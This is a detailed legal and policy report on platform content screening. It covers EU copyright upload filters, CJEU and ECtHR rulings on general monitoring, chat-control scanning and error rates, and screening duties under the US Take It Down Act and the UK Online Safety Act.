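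The sketch uses twelve seconds, about 7% of the song, and combines them with the comedian's own material. Unless the comedian earns significant money from it, the platform must publish it and notify the label. If the label complains, the platform has a week to decide, and the sketch normally stays online in the meantime. A rightholder the platform has recognised as trustworthy can get the sketch blocked immediately if a person has checked it and keeping it online would seriously harm the song's earnings. The platform pays for the use while the presumption applies.

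The label can still have the sketch removed if it doesn't qualify as a parody or fall under another exception. The fifteen-second rule decides only what happens before anyone has judged the clip. Its advantage is that software can measure a clip's length but can't judge whether it is mockery. The rule is also crude, because somebody who plays fifteen seconds of a chorus over holiday photographs gets the same initial protection as the comedian, while a parodist who needs forty seconds has to know that they can mark the upload. The Advocate General had observed that an extract's length can't settle whether an exception applies, but that a filter can leave a margin within which one is reasonably conceivable, as the German rule does.

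### Uneven national laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and most states passed theirs late. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) records that four states met the June 2021 deadline, sixteen followed by the end of 2022 and six in 2023. Poland, which had lost its case in the meantime, was last, in August 2024.

The laws also differ in substance. The European Pirate Party's *Review of the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive* (2026), a submission from a party that campaigns for digital rights, praises Germany and Austria for protecting lawful uploads before any block. It criticises Spain and Italy for requiring disputed uploads to stay offline until somebody has resolved the dispute, and says most other states added no such safeguards. This is an advocate's account, but if it is accurate, the comedian's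 sketch could have very different fates:

| Rule | When the sketch matches the song | If there is a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance, ordinary song | Goes online | A person reviews it after the label's notice |
| Commission guidance, earmarked song | May wait for a quick human check | Depends on the platform's review |
| German act | Goes online | Normally stays online until the platform decides |
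| Spanish and Italian laws, as the European Pirate Party describes them | The platform may block it | Stays offline until the dispute ends |

Lawyers disagree about whether states must write such safeguards into their laws. The IPKat (2022), an intellectual property blog, argues that the CJEU found sufficient safeguards in Article 17, so a state that copies its wording has complied. On this view, the court's warning about fundamental rights is mainly for national judges, who must interpret the text properly. States should not add conditions to the EU text, which would also make the law less uniform across the EU.

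This argument has a practical weakness. Copying the article into national law also copies the conflict between paragraphs 4 and 7, which the platform then has to resolve until a case reaches a judge. Few people will go to court over a forty-second sketch. The Advocate General also said that member states and the Commission should work out the detailed rules for applying the safeguards, which supports the German approach better than The IPKat's. The court was less explicit, telling states to choose an interpretation that strikes a fair balance between the rights involved.

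According to Wolters Kluwer's review, only nine states had fully adopted the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche before the directive. By June 2024, 23 of the 26 states that had implemented the directive had done so. The reviewer credits the protests for this increase, because lawmakers added protections for users to win enough support for Article 17. But COMMUNIA reported in May 2026 that several states allow these uses only on the platforms that Article 17 covers. A comedian in one of those states may be free to post a parody on YouTube but not on a personal website.

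### Evidence on overblocking since 2019

The filters did not destroy online culture, as some protesters had feared they would. The best-known estimate of wrong blocks comes from the same Wolters Kluwer review. Its author had earlier argued that overblocking was real and now calls it marginal. In the second half of 2023, YouTube processed 1.02 billion Content ID claims, and uploaders filed 94,343 appeals through a fast-track procedure available only for blocked videos. About 45% of such appeals fail, so the reviewer estimates around 50,000 wrong blocks, or 0.005% of all claims.

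This percentage understates the problem. More than 90% of the claims were about advertising income, not blocking. That leaves at most about 100 million blocking claims, so 50,000 wrong blocks are at least 0.05% of them. The estimate also leaves out wrongly blocked uploaders who did not use the fast-track appeal. If only one in twenty used it, there were about a million wrong blocks in six months. That would still be a small share of YouTube's uploads, but it would affect a considerable number of people.

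The figures can't isolate the effect of Article 17 either. They cover YouTube's users worldwide, and YouTube began publishing them only in 2021, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. YouTube had already been filtering for years before the directive, so a large change there was never very likely.

Article 17's effect on other platforms is harder to assess. The European Pirate Party says it has driven widespread adoption of automated recognition on major platforms, while Wolters Kluwer's reviewer concludes that it has not made such systems more common. Neither offers figures for platforms other than YouTube. When the Commission studied the lighter rules for small new services in 2024, only one of the 23 states that answered knew of a service to which these rules applied, and no platform replied to the Commission's questions.

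Disputes over advertising income may affect more users than blocking does. Paragraph 7 protects the availability of lawful uploads but doesn't mention the money they earn. If a label leaves a lawful parody sketch online but takes its advertising income, the sketch is still available, even though the label had no right to the income.

It also remains unclear whether Article 17 narrowed the value gap. Wolters Kluwer's reviewer suspects that it did little for authors and performers, because neither platforms nor rightholders' organisations have announced any success. Their silence is weak evidence, since licence terms are usually confidential and neither side gains much by publishing them.

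### The 2026 review

The directive required the Commission to review it, but not before 7 June 2026. In March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution that called EU copyright law inadequate for generative AI. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* that it was preparing the review and would consider changes to deal with AI.

Reports give different dates for the consultation partly because there were two exercises. A Commission contractor had opened a survey by mid-May that was to run for about a month. The Commission's separate public call for evidence ran from 18 May to 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). Some submissions cite 13 May, the date on the call's reference document.

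The call covered both the review of the 2019 directive and a possible new law. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reports that the Commission preferred a separate "targeted initiative" to reopening the directive, which had caused a fierce fight. The initiative's planned subjects include generative AI, piracy of live broadcasts, and royalties for recorded music. A direct rewrite of Article 17 therefore looks unlikely, although the Commission is also collecting evidence on how the article has worked.

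Users' groups want more than guidance, and the European Pirate Party asks for binding EU rules that protect parody, criticism and quotation before a platform blocks anything. It also suggests using regulations, which apply directly in every member state, to end the differences between national laws. It accepts enforcement for live broadcasts but opposes fast-changing block lists that a judge has not approved in advance.

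In the Commission's 2024 consultation, fourteen respondents representing rightholders said that services might abuse the lighter rules for new companies, and some alleged that services changed their legal form to keep qualifying. No member state had received a report of such abuse. Rightholders also said that recognition technology was affordable even for small firms, while an organisation representing start-ups said the duty to remove works was a heavy burden for companies with few resources. Neither side supplied evidence of what the tools cost.

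The review is due to end with a report to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, but the directive sets no deadline for it. Until the law changes, platforms and national courts must follow the 2022 judgment and any rules national legislatures have added.

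## EU limits on compulsory screening

The EU's ban on general monitoring, which Poland relied on in its copyright case, covers every kind of content. Member states may not require a platform to monitor everything on its service, but they may order it to look for something specific. This distinction is hard to apply because software that looks for one photograph has to examine every photograph users upload. The CJEU has been trying to define the distinction since 2011, and its December 2025 judgment on online marketplaces fits badly with its earlier rulings.

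### Two filters the court refused

SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and writers, found that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were using file-sharing software to exchange songs. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to stop them. To comply, Scarlet would have had to inspect all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense, pick out the files containing SABAM's works, decide which customers were sharing them unlawfully, and block those transfers.

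In Scarlet Extended v SABAM (2011), the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow courts to order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringement. The filter would have amounted to general monitoring, processed data about every customer and interfered with Scarlet's freedom to run its business. The court added that the filter might block lawful transfers, since copyright exceptions differ between countries and some works are out of copyright. Three months later, in SABAM v Netlog, it rejected the same kind of filter for a social network, for nearly the same reasons.

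The filter SABAM requested had so many faults that it is unclear from either judgment which of them made the monitoring general. If SABAM had named ten songs and paid for the software, the filter would have been cheaper for the provider and more accurate, but it would still have inspected every user's files.

### One insult, every post

The court faced that problem in Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Greens and called their parliamentary leader, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a "corrupt oaf", among other things. Austrian courts found the post unlawful, and the country's Supreme Court asked how far an order against Facebook could go. The CJEU answered that an order may cover identical posts, whoever publishes them. It may also cover "equivalent" posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words, as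 long as the order specifies what to look for, such as the person's name. Tuchtfeld (2023), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, stresses that under the ruling the platform must not have to "carry out an independent assessment" of whether a post is legal.

Facebook can't find copies of one insult without scanning all its users' posts, so this order leads to monitoring as broad as SABAM's filter if "general" describes whose posts the software examines. The court's rulings are consistent only if the word describes what the software looks for and how much the platform must decide for itself. On that reading, a court can require Facebook to check a billion posts for a sentence that a judge has condemned, but can't require it to work out which of those posts are defamatory.

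On this reading, the distinction does little to protect privacy, since the software scans everyone's posts either way. It protects speech more, because a search for one condemned sentence puts far fewer lawful posts at risk. A news report that quotes the insult will still match, so the protection is incomplete.

### What the DSA leaves to platforms

Article 8 of the DSA repeats the ban on general monitoring duties. Recital 30, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that such a duty must not arise in law or in practice, but allows orders in specific cases. Both provisions limit what states can demand, but neither stops a company from choosing to scan everything.

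In 2021 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee also tried to limit platforms' voluntary use of filters. Its opinion on the draft Digital Services Act, prepared by the Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer, would have banned most upload filters. The proposal failed, and the final law regulates how platforms use automated moderation but allows them to use it before publication. A ban would have protected users from mistaken blocks, but it would also have made it harder to stop scams and spam, which make up much of what filters catch.

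Under Article 7 of the DSA, a host does not lose its safe harbour merely because it checks content voluntarily and in good faith. If it finds an unlawful post, it must still act quickly to stay protected.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It may not order a general filter, but a platform can use one as evidence that it took hate speech seriously. Platforms must also assess risks to freedom of expression, so in principle the Commission could object to overblocking. However, missed posts are much easier to find than blocked ones, so a regulator will probably hear more about them.

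### One hour for terrorist content

Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a host to remove an item within one hour. If the host has never received such an order, the authority must normally explain the procedure at least twelve hours before issuing one. A host that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

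An authority can also decide that a host is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders within a year. The host must then take measures against the material, but it chooses which ones. The regulation expressly rules out a general monitoring duty or an obligation to use automated tools.

In practice, a file-sharing service with three employees can either pay somebody to be on call every night or match uploads against hashes of known propaganda and hope that no order arrives. Matching is cheaper, but it can't apply the regulation's exclusion for material published for journalism, education, art or research.

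It is uncertain whether the one-hour rule amounts to the indirect duty that recital 30 rejects. In Poland's case, the CJEU attributed platforms' filtering to the copyright law, even though the law never mentioned filtering, because large platforms had no other way to comply. That argument is weaker here because a host can comply with the one-hour rule by acting on removal orders as they arrive, but it is stronger for services too small to employ a night shift.

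### Comments on news sites

The European Court of Human Rights, which also covers states outside the EU, has been more accepting of filters than the EU's Court of Justice. Its ruling in Delfi AS v. Estonia (2015) allows but does not require states to hold a news site liable for clearly unlawful comments, such as hate speech and threats of violence, even before anyone complains.

Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete (MTE) and Index.hu v. Hungary (2016) limited when a site must act without a complaint. Readers had posted crude attacks on the business practices of two property websites. The comments were offensive but contained no hate speech or threats, and the ECtHR found that removing them after a complaint would have been an adequate remedy. After these two cases, a site's duty to act without a complaint depended mainly on how bad the comments were.

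Sanchez v. France (2023) concerned a local politician rather than a company. A French court had fined Julien Sanchez, of the far-right Front National, for being slow to delete other people's comments about Muslims from his public Facebook wall. The ECtHR found no violation of his freedom of expression. It spoke in favour of "subsequent moderation or automatic filtering" only in passing, but repeated the remark that September in Zöchling v. Austria.

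Christa Zöchling, a journalist, received death threats and insults in the comments on a right-wing Austrian news portal. The portal deleted them within hours of her complaint, blocked the users and gave her their email addresses, but the email providers refused to identify them. A Vienna court decided that the portal had done enough. The ECtHR found that court's reasoning inadequate because the court had not weighed both sides' interests or considered what the portal could have done in advance. Earlier articles about Zöchling had drawn similar abuse, so the portal could have expected more.

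Tuchtfeld argues that the ECtHR overlooked why it matters when a platform checks posts. If the platform waits for a complaint, everyone can speak first and answer for it afterwards. He says that filtering in advance treats every user as a possible offender, and compares it to locking up protesters in case their march turns violent. He accepts exceptions for child abuse images and for dangers such as a terrorist's bomb. He also fears that Zöchling requires what Delfi only permitted, so that a state could violate a victim's right to privacy if it doesn't penalise a site that waits for complaints.

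Tuchtfeld himself offers narrower readings, which are more convincing than his warning. The remark about filtering was not essential to either decision, the violation in Zöchling concerned the national court's reasoning, and the main cases involved news portals whose own articles provoke arguments. Because the ECtHR's remark uses the word "or", a site can also satisfy it without an upload filter by reviewing comments soon after they appear. Still, a lawyer advising a small news site would probably recommend a filter, or closing the comments.

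### An advertisement in Cluj

On 1 August 2018 somebody posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services, and it included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it, and it stayed online there.

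A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000. A second court reversed the decision because Russmedia was only a host, and the Court of Appeal of Cluj asked the CJEU for guidance. Russmedia had complied with the rules the EU had followed since 2000, but its compliance had barely helped the woman.

Her lawyers could also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It defines a "controller" as whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A controller must be able to show that the processing is lawful. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Publishing such data usually requires the person's explicit consent.

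Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU in February 2025 to rule largely for Russmedia. He thought the marketplace processed the contents of advertisements on the advertisers' behalf, not as a controller. In his view, it had to check the identity of advertisers who registered with it but did not have to inspect their advertisements before publication, and it could rely on the safe harbour if its role was neutral.

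The judges disagreed and held that Russmedia was a controller because the advertisement reached the public only through its site, according to the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 2 December 2025. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that Russmedia was not publishing advertisements solely for the advertiser, because its terms let it copy, modify, translate and pass them on, and remove them at any time. It also allowed anonymous advertisements and decided how to present them. A false claim about someone's sex life counts as sensitive data just as a true one does.

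A marketplace in Russmedia's position must therefore do the following before it publishes an advertisement:

1. Identify whether the advertisement contains sensitive data.
2. If it does, verify whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
3. If the advertiser is someone else, refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in the GDPR applies.

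After publication, the marketplace must also take technical measures to discourage other sites from copying such advertisements. Woods points out that this is not strict liability, so a copy elsewhere doesn't prove that the marketplace broke the law, but it is still unclear which measures are enough.

The facts of Russmedia make a strong case for these duties. The company removed the advertisement within an hour and could hardly have acted faster, but that was still too slow. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner can post her photograph and phone number for free, and an identity check would stop him or at least make him traceable.

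### Why this is supposedly not general monitoring

Russmedia argued that it was protected by the safe harbour in the Electronic Commerce Directive, which also bans general monitoring. The CJEU answered that the directive excludes data protection matters from its scope, so it can't weaken the GDPR. The court then held that, in any case, the GDPR duties could not count as general monitoring. Woods notes that the judges gave no further explanation.

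There is a possible explanation. A marketplace has to look for one category of information, and it does so to keep its own processing lawful, whereas SABAM wanted Scarlet to police its customers. But the category is very wide, and the court itself wants judges to interpret it broadly. Woods contrasts the search for known child abuse images, where the software compares files with a list. No list exists of sentences that reveal somebody's illness or religion. The four situations look like this:

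| Case | What the software searches | What it looks for | Who decides whether a match is unlawful | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet and Netlog | All traffic or uploads | Everything in SABAM's repertoire | The company | Forbidden |
| Glawischnig-Piesczek | All posts | One insult and close variants | A court, beforehand | Allowed |
| Poland's copyright case | All uploads | Works that rightholders identify | The match must make it clear without an independent assessment | Allowed |
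| Russmedia | All advertisements | Any sensitive data about a person | The marketplace | Required |

The court's copyright ruling excluded filters that require the platform to make its own legal judgement. Russmedia requires such a judgement whenever an advertisement mentions somebody else's sensitive data. Suppose parents advertise a sponsored run for their adult son, naming him and saying he has leukaemia. A language model can recognise the illness, but it can't tell from the text whether he agreed to the disclosure. The marketplace can ask for proof, which costs money and delays the advertisement, or refuse to publish anything about another person's health. Refusing is cheaper, and the law gives the marketplace little reason to avoid it.

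Users also lose some anonymity. For example, someone who advertises a meeting for gay teenagers in a small town and mentions their own experience may first have to prove their identity to a company. Woods thinks it is unclear what level of verification would satisfy the court.

### How far Russmedia reaches

The judgment concerned a marketplace, but social networks share many of the features that made Russmedia a controller. They also have broad terms of use, allow pseudonyms, earn money from advertising and choose what to promote. Woods reads the court's list of features as alternatives, any of which might be enough, and concludes that the duties could extend to ordinary posts. Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) goes much further, claiming that it is now effectively impossible to run a site with user-generated content in the EU.

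That is an exaggeration, because sites have continued to operate and the duty to verify arises only for sensitive data. But the alarm has a sound basis. If the full duties applied to a social network, a user who wrote that a friend had voted Green would have to prove the friend's consent before the post appeared. A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by giving more weight to freedom of expression, which the GDPR recognises, but the judgment does not clearly limit the duties.

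The safe harbour still applies to claims outside the GDPR, so a marketplace that acts quickly after a complaint can escape defamation damages but still owe compensation under the GDPR. Woods adds that a host that inspects everything in advance may no longer be neutral enough to keep its safe harbour at all. The DSA's protection for voluntary checks may not help, since these checks are compulsory. The DSA also applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, whereas the older e-Commerce Directive excluded data protection outright, and Woods is unsure whether this wording would change the result.

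Two further CJEU rulings in 2026 added to the pressure on hosts. One, in the joined cases WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System, concerned online pornography and a driving app. The other, AGCOM v Google Ireland, concerned a dispute between Google and Italy's communications regulator. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) treats these rulings and Russmedia as a significant narrowing of the hosting exemption. *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026), written for the EFF in July, warned that the court's latest ruling could unintentionally harm freedom of expression. In September, *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (FitzGerald, 2026) argued that the pornography and driving-app judgment had quietly gutted Europe's equivalent of Section 230, and that the court had not given the explanation it owed.

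These criticisms come mostly from people who valued the old safe harbour, and none of the three rulings imposes a general duty on hosts to install upload filters. But if removing content after a complaint gives hosts less protection from liability, they have more reason to screen it before publication.

### Scanning private messages

The distinction is hardest to apply to private communication. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order a service to search for abuse images and for grooming, meaning an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Orders could cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company would have to search those messages on the user's device before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. Opponents called the plan "chat control".

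Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages, as did the member states after years of negotiation. The dispute then moved to voluntary scanning by companies.

Companies need permission even to scan messages voluntarily, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages and has covered webmail and chat services since December 2020. A temporary exemption adopted in 2021 let them scan for child abuse. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, after talks on extending it failed in March. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) quotes a Council spokesperson who blamed MEPs for insisting on a narrower scope. Parliament amended a new version on 9 July, and the Council gave final approval on 23 July, as CADE's *Council of the EU approves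 interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports.

The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows scanning until 3 April 2028. It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Software may search text only for patterns that suggest abuse, without determining what the conversation is about. A person must confirm suspected grooming, and any image not already on a list, before the company reports it. Companies must tell users that they scan, offer a complaints procedure and publish their error rates.

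### Two ways to count a false report

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error rates from five companies that reported on their scanning in 2023 and 2024. LinkedIn found only three images in two years, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. The other three each measured something different.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate measures |
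|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of all items it acted on |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Suspected new images or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Google's error rate is the most informative for known images, though it is based on ten errors in 2024. Meta's is probably too low, like other rates based on restored items. Yubo's shows how much harder it is to find new material.

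The Commission adds that some tools produce a false match only once in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it would expect one false match about every five years. Google's ten rejected matches suggest that most real errors have other causes, such as a wrong entry on a list or a loose setting.

Screening for new images is different because they are so rare among private files. Microsoft identified 2.7 in every million of its items (0.00027%) as child abuse material. The true share may be higher, since Microsoft can't count what it missed. But if a classifier caught 95% of such images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 wrong flags in every million items and fewer than three correct ones. Human confirmation would keep the wrong flags from the police, but at Microsoft's volume reviewers would look at 9.6 million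 innocent private files a year.

Opponents prefer to cite police figures. A 2025 joint statement by Germany's interior ministry (BMI), federal criminal police office (BKA) and commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM) reports that the police received 205,728 reports in 2024 from the American clearing house that collects them. Only 106,353 (52%) concerned anything criminal under German law. heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the BKA eventually passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities.

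The other 48% is not the software's error rate, because companies report under American law, and Sweden told the Commission that some reports describe things that are legal in Sweden. The reports cover public posts as well as private messages. Whether the software or the legal definition was at fault makes little difference to a person whose holiday photograph reaches the police. Both sides' numbers can be correct, since nearly every flagged image may match the company's list while about half of the reports reveal no German crime.

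Nobody has good figures for the benefits either. Germany counted 19,344 child victims in 2024, but that includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children it identified through the clearing house's reports, and found six from a year in which it received 18,276 reports. The Commission answers that the number of children rescued is the wrong measure for so serious a crime, and that removing images also spares victims further harm. It concedes that its data are "insufficient" to settle whether the scanning is proportionate, yet concludes that nothing indicates it is disproportionate. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls this an argument from ignorance. He is right that missing evidence can't justify a permanent law, but it doesn't show that scanning is useless.

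ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, lists the fear of many false positives among the "myths" about the regulation and says that detecting new images and grooming saves lives. The best reason to accept a less accurate tool is that a new image may lead the police to a child who is still in danger, while a known image usually records past abuse.

### The talks in December 2026

The negotiators disagree about this extension. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which reports that at least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, require prior approval (from a judge, according to Rudl), and let authorities compel companies to carry out these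 searches.

The ban on general monitoring duties favours Parliament's version, since a search of one suspect's messages is specific in every sense. The ban doesn't directly apply to the governments' version, because a company that scans by choice is under no duty. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the German Bar Association's president, Stefan von Raumer, who argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because it is voluntary. The temporary regulation partly supports him. Its preamble states that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, so the EU must still justify permitting it.

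The sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, found the negotiators too rigid and considered turning to the leaders of Parliament's political groups. It denies having contacted the leaders. By late November the three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages entirely. Reuter reports that a document leaked on 1 December contains an Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of encryption from the voluntary rules. The bar association fears that this would let companies scan messages on users' devices before encryption. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

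The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary regulation until April 2028.

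## Screening duties outside the EU

The EU's ban on general monitoring does not apply in the United States, Britain, India or China, so any limit on screening duties there must come from national law. American federal law requires platforms to remove an intimate image after the person in it complains. British law requires platforms to prevent people from seeing certain illegal content. India requires large platforms to check whether an upload is AI-generated before displaying it, and China requires platforms to review posts for political as well as criminal content.

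| Country | What the platform must do | Trigger | Largest penalty | Remedy for a wrongly blocked user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | A signed request from the person depicted | $53,088 per violation | None in the Act |
| United Kingdom | Take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content | None needed | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Complaint to the platform |
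| India | Check and label AI-generated uploads, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an order | The upload, or an order from a court or official | Loss of the safe harbour | Complaint to the platform, then to a committee the government appoints |
| China | Stop prohibited content, and review some kinds before publication | None needed | 10 million yuan, closure or loss of licence | Complaint to the platform |

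### The Take It Down Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed in May 2025, lets people demand the removal of intimate images of themselves posted online without their consent. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it was posted without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The duty applies to most websites, apps and online services that host users' posts, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick.

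This text does not oblige the network to stop the man from uploading the picture again on Thursday. Whether the Act forces filtering in practice depends on what "known" means. If it covers only copies the platform has already come across, the platform has little to search for, but if it covers every copy of a picture the platform knows, the platform has to search everything it hosts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, prefers the second reading. It tells platforms in its guidance that victims do not need to report duplicates and that the platform must find and remove them within the same 48 hours. A large network would do this by hashing the photograph and comparing the hash with those of its stored files. Checking new uploads the same way would then take little extra work. The FTC suggests that platforms "consider" checking new uploads and sharing the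 hashes through StopNCII, the list of intimate images that victims supply.

The Act therefore doesn't require an upload filter, but it makes large platforms build most of one. The risk of fines also encourages filtering. If the FTC counted every surviving copy as a separate violation, 100 copies could cost a platform $5.3 million. A critic quoted by CyberScoop thinks fines on this scale give platforms a reason to "take anything that comes down the complaint line".

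The removal duty also covers more than the crime the Act creates. Publishing a picture of an adult is a crime under the Act only if, among other things, the picture is not a matter of public concern and the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public setting. The removal section has neither condition. Publishing a news photograph of a woman who bared her breasts at a protest would not be a crime, but she could later ask a platform to delete it, and a platform that refused would risk liability if it had misread the law.

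The photographer would have no right of appeal. Unlike the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the Take It Down Act neither lets an uploader answer a notice with a counter-notice nor makes people liable for knowingly false claims. It also protects platforms from lawsuits over material they removed in good faith because its publication looked unlawful, even if the publication was lawful. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* points out that little stops somebody from impersonating the person in the picture, and suggests that Congress add an appeals process.

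From the victim's point of view, the law does too little in advance. Most of the harm to the woman in the example may happen on Monday, but the network can lawfully leave the picture up until Wednesday. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so the man may get around it by cropping the photograph. A perceptual hash would catch the cropped version, but the Act doesn't require one.

American courts may still narrow the law. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) says a court could apply strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test for a law to pass, because the Act singles out speech by its content. The highest courts of six states have upheld criminal laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but those laws had no removal procedure. A platform could also argue that Section 230 still shields it, since the Act doesn't mention that protection.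 Whether the removal part covers deepfakes is also arguable. The criminal part treats real images and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only intimate depictions. The definitions suggest that these include forgeries, and the FTC says they do.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026 and has not yet addressed these questions. The FTC wrote to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. A week later it sent warnings to twelve "nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to the FTC, these sites appeared to have no procedure for removal requests. That violation is easy to identify and doesn't test how hard a platform must look for copies.

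Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler was the first person sentenced under the Act's criminal provisions. In September he received 15 years for offences involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act allows at most two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor, so his sentence must reflect many counts or other crimes.

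### Britain's duty to prevent

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to take proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering priority illegal content", whether or not anyone has complained. That category covers terrorism, child sexual abuse and many other offences, including fraud, assisting suicide, assisting unlawful immigration and stirring up racial hatred. Ofcom enforces the duty.

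In June 2023, while the House of Lords was debating the Bill, the barristers Dan Squires and Emma Foubister concluded that this duty was a prior restraint. They wrote their opinion, *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill*, for the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. They argued that a platform can't "prevent" people from "encountering" a post unless software checks it at upload. The Bill didn't explicitly require such checks, but in their view it assumed platforms would use them.

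Critics also objected to the standard of proof. A platform has to treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of the offence is present and no such grounds to think that a defence would succeed. Many elements aren't visible in a post. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty, which depends on what the author was thinking. A person accused of using abusive words can argue that the conduct was reasonable, but the evidence for that usually isn't in the post.

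The barristers gave two examples from politics. Expressing an opinion that supports a banned organisation can be a terrorism offence, and Hamas is banned in Britain, so a filter would have to separate support for Hamas from ordinary argument about who governs Gaza. The government had also suggested that the immigration offence could cover pictures of people crossing the Channel in small boats if the post showed the crossing "in a positive light", which software could not determine from a photograph without a caption.

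Squires and Foubister thought the scheme might therefore breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires any restriction on speech to be foreseeable. A person worried about an ordinary speech offence can consult a lawyer beforehand and defend the post in court afterwards. But if a filter blocked an upload, the user might not find out, since the Bill did not require platforms to tell them. Users could complain to the platform, but the Bill set no deadline for an answer and offered no compensation. Platforms faced fines of up to a tenth of their global revenue for letting too much through. The barristers suggested a higher standard than "reasonable grounds" or a better balance of incentives.

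The Act as passed kept the duty and the standard of proof. The government defends the duty on grounds of proportionality. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, told Parliament in November 2026 that providers must put proportionate systems in place and that people should be able to take part in online life without serious and preventable harm (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). This explains the duty's purpose but doesn't address the barristers' point about defences that software can't see. Proportionality does limit the duty, however. A service need not install a filter for every offence on the list, and it can also reduce what people encounter by changing its design, for example by stopping strangers from messaging children.

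A service that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having complied with the Act. A service that chooses other measures must be able to show that they meet the duty. Officials describe the force of the codes in different ways. Ofcom "recommends" measures. When the government presented one of them to Parliament in June 2026, it spoke of a "clear legal expectation" that services would use hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent" tools (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 1st June 2026*, 2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in the headline of *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that new laws would "force" pornography sites to use the technology. In practice, a small company that can't afford to prove its own method equivalent has little choice but to use hash matching.

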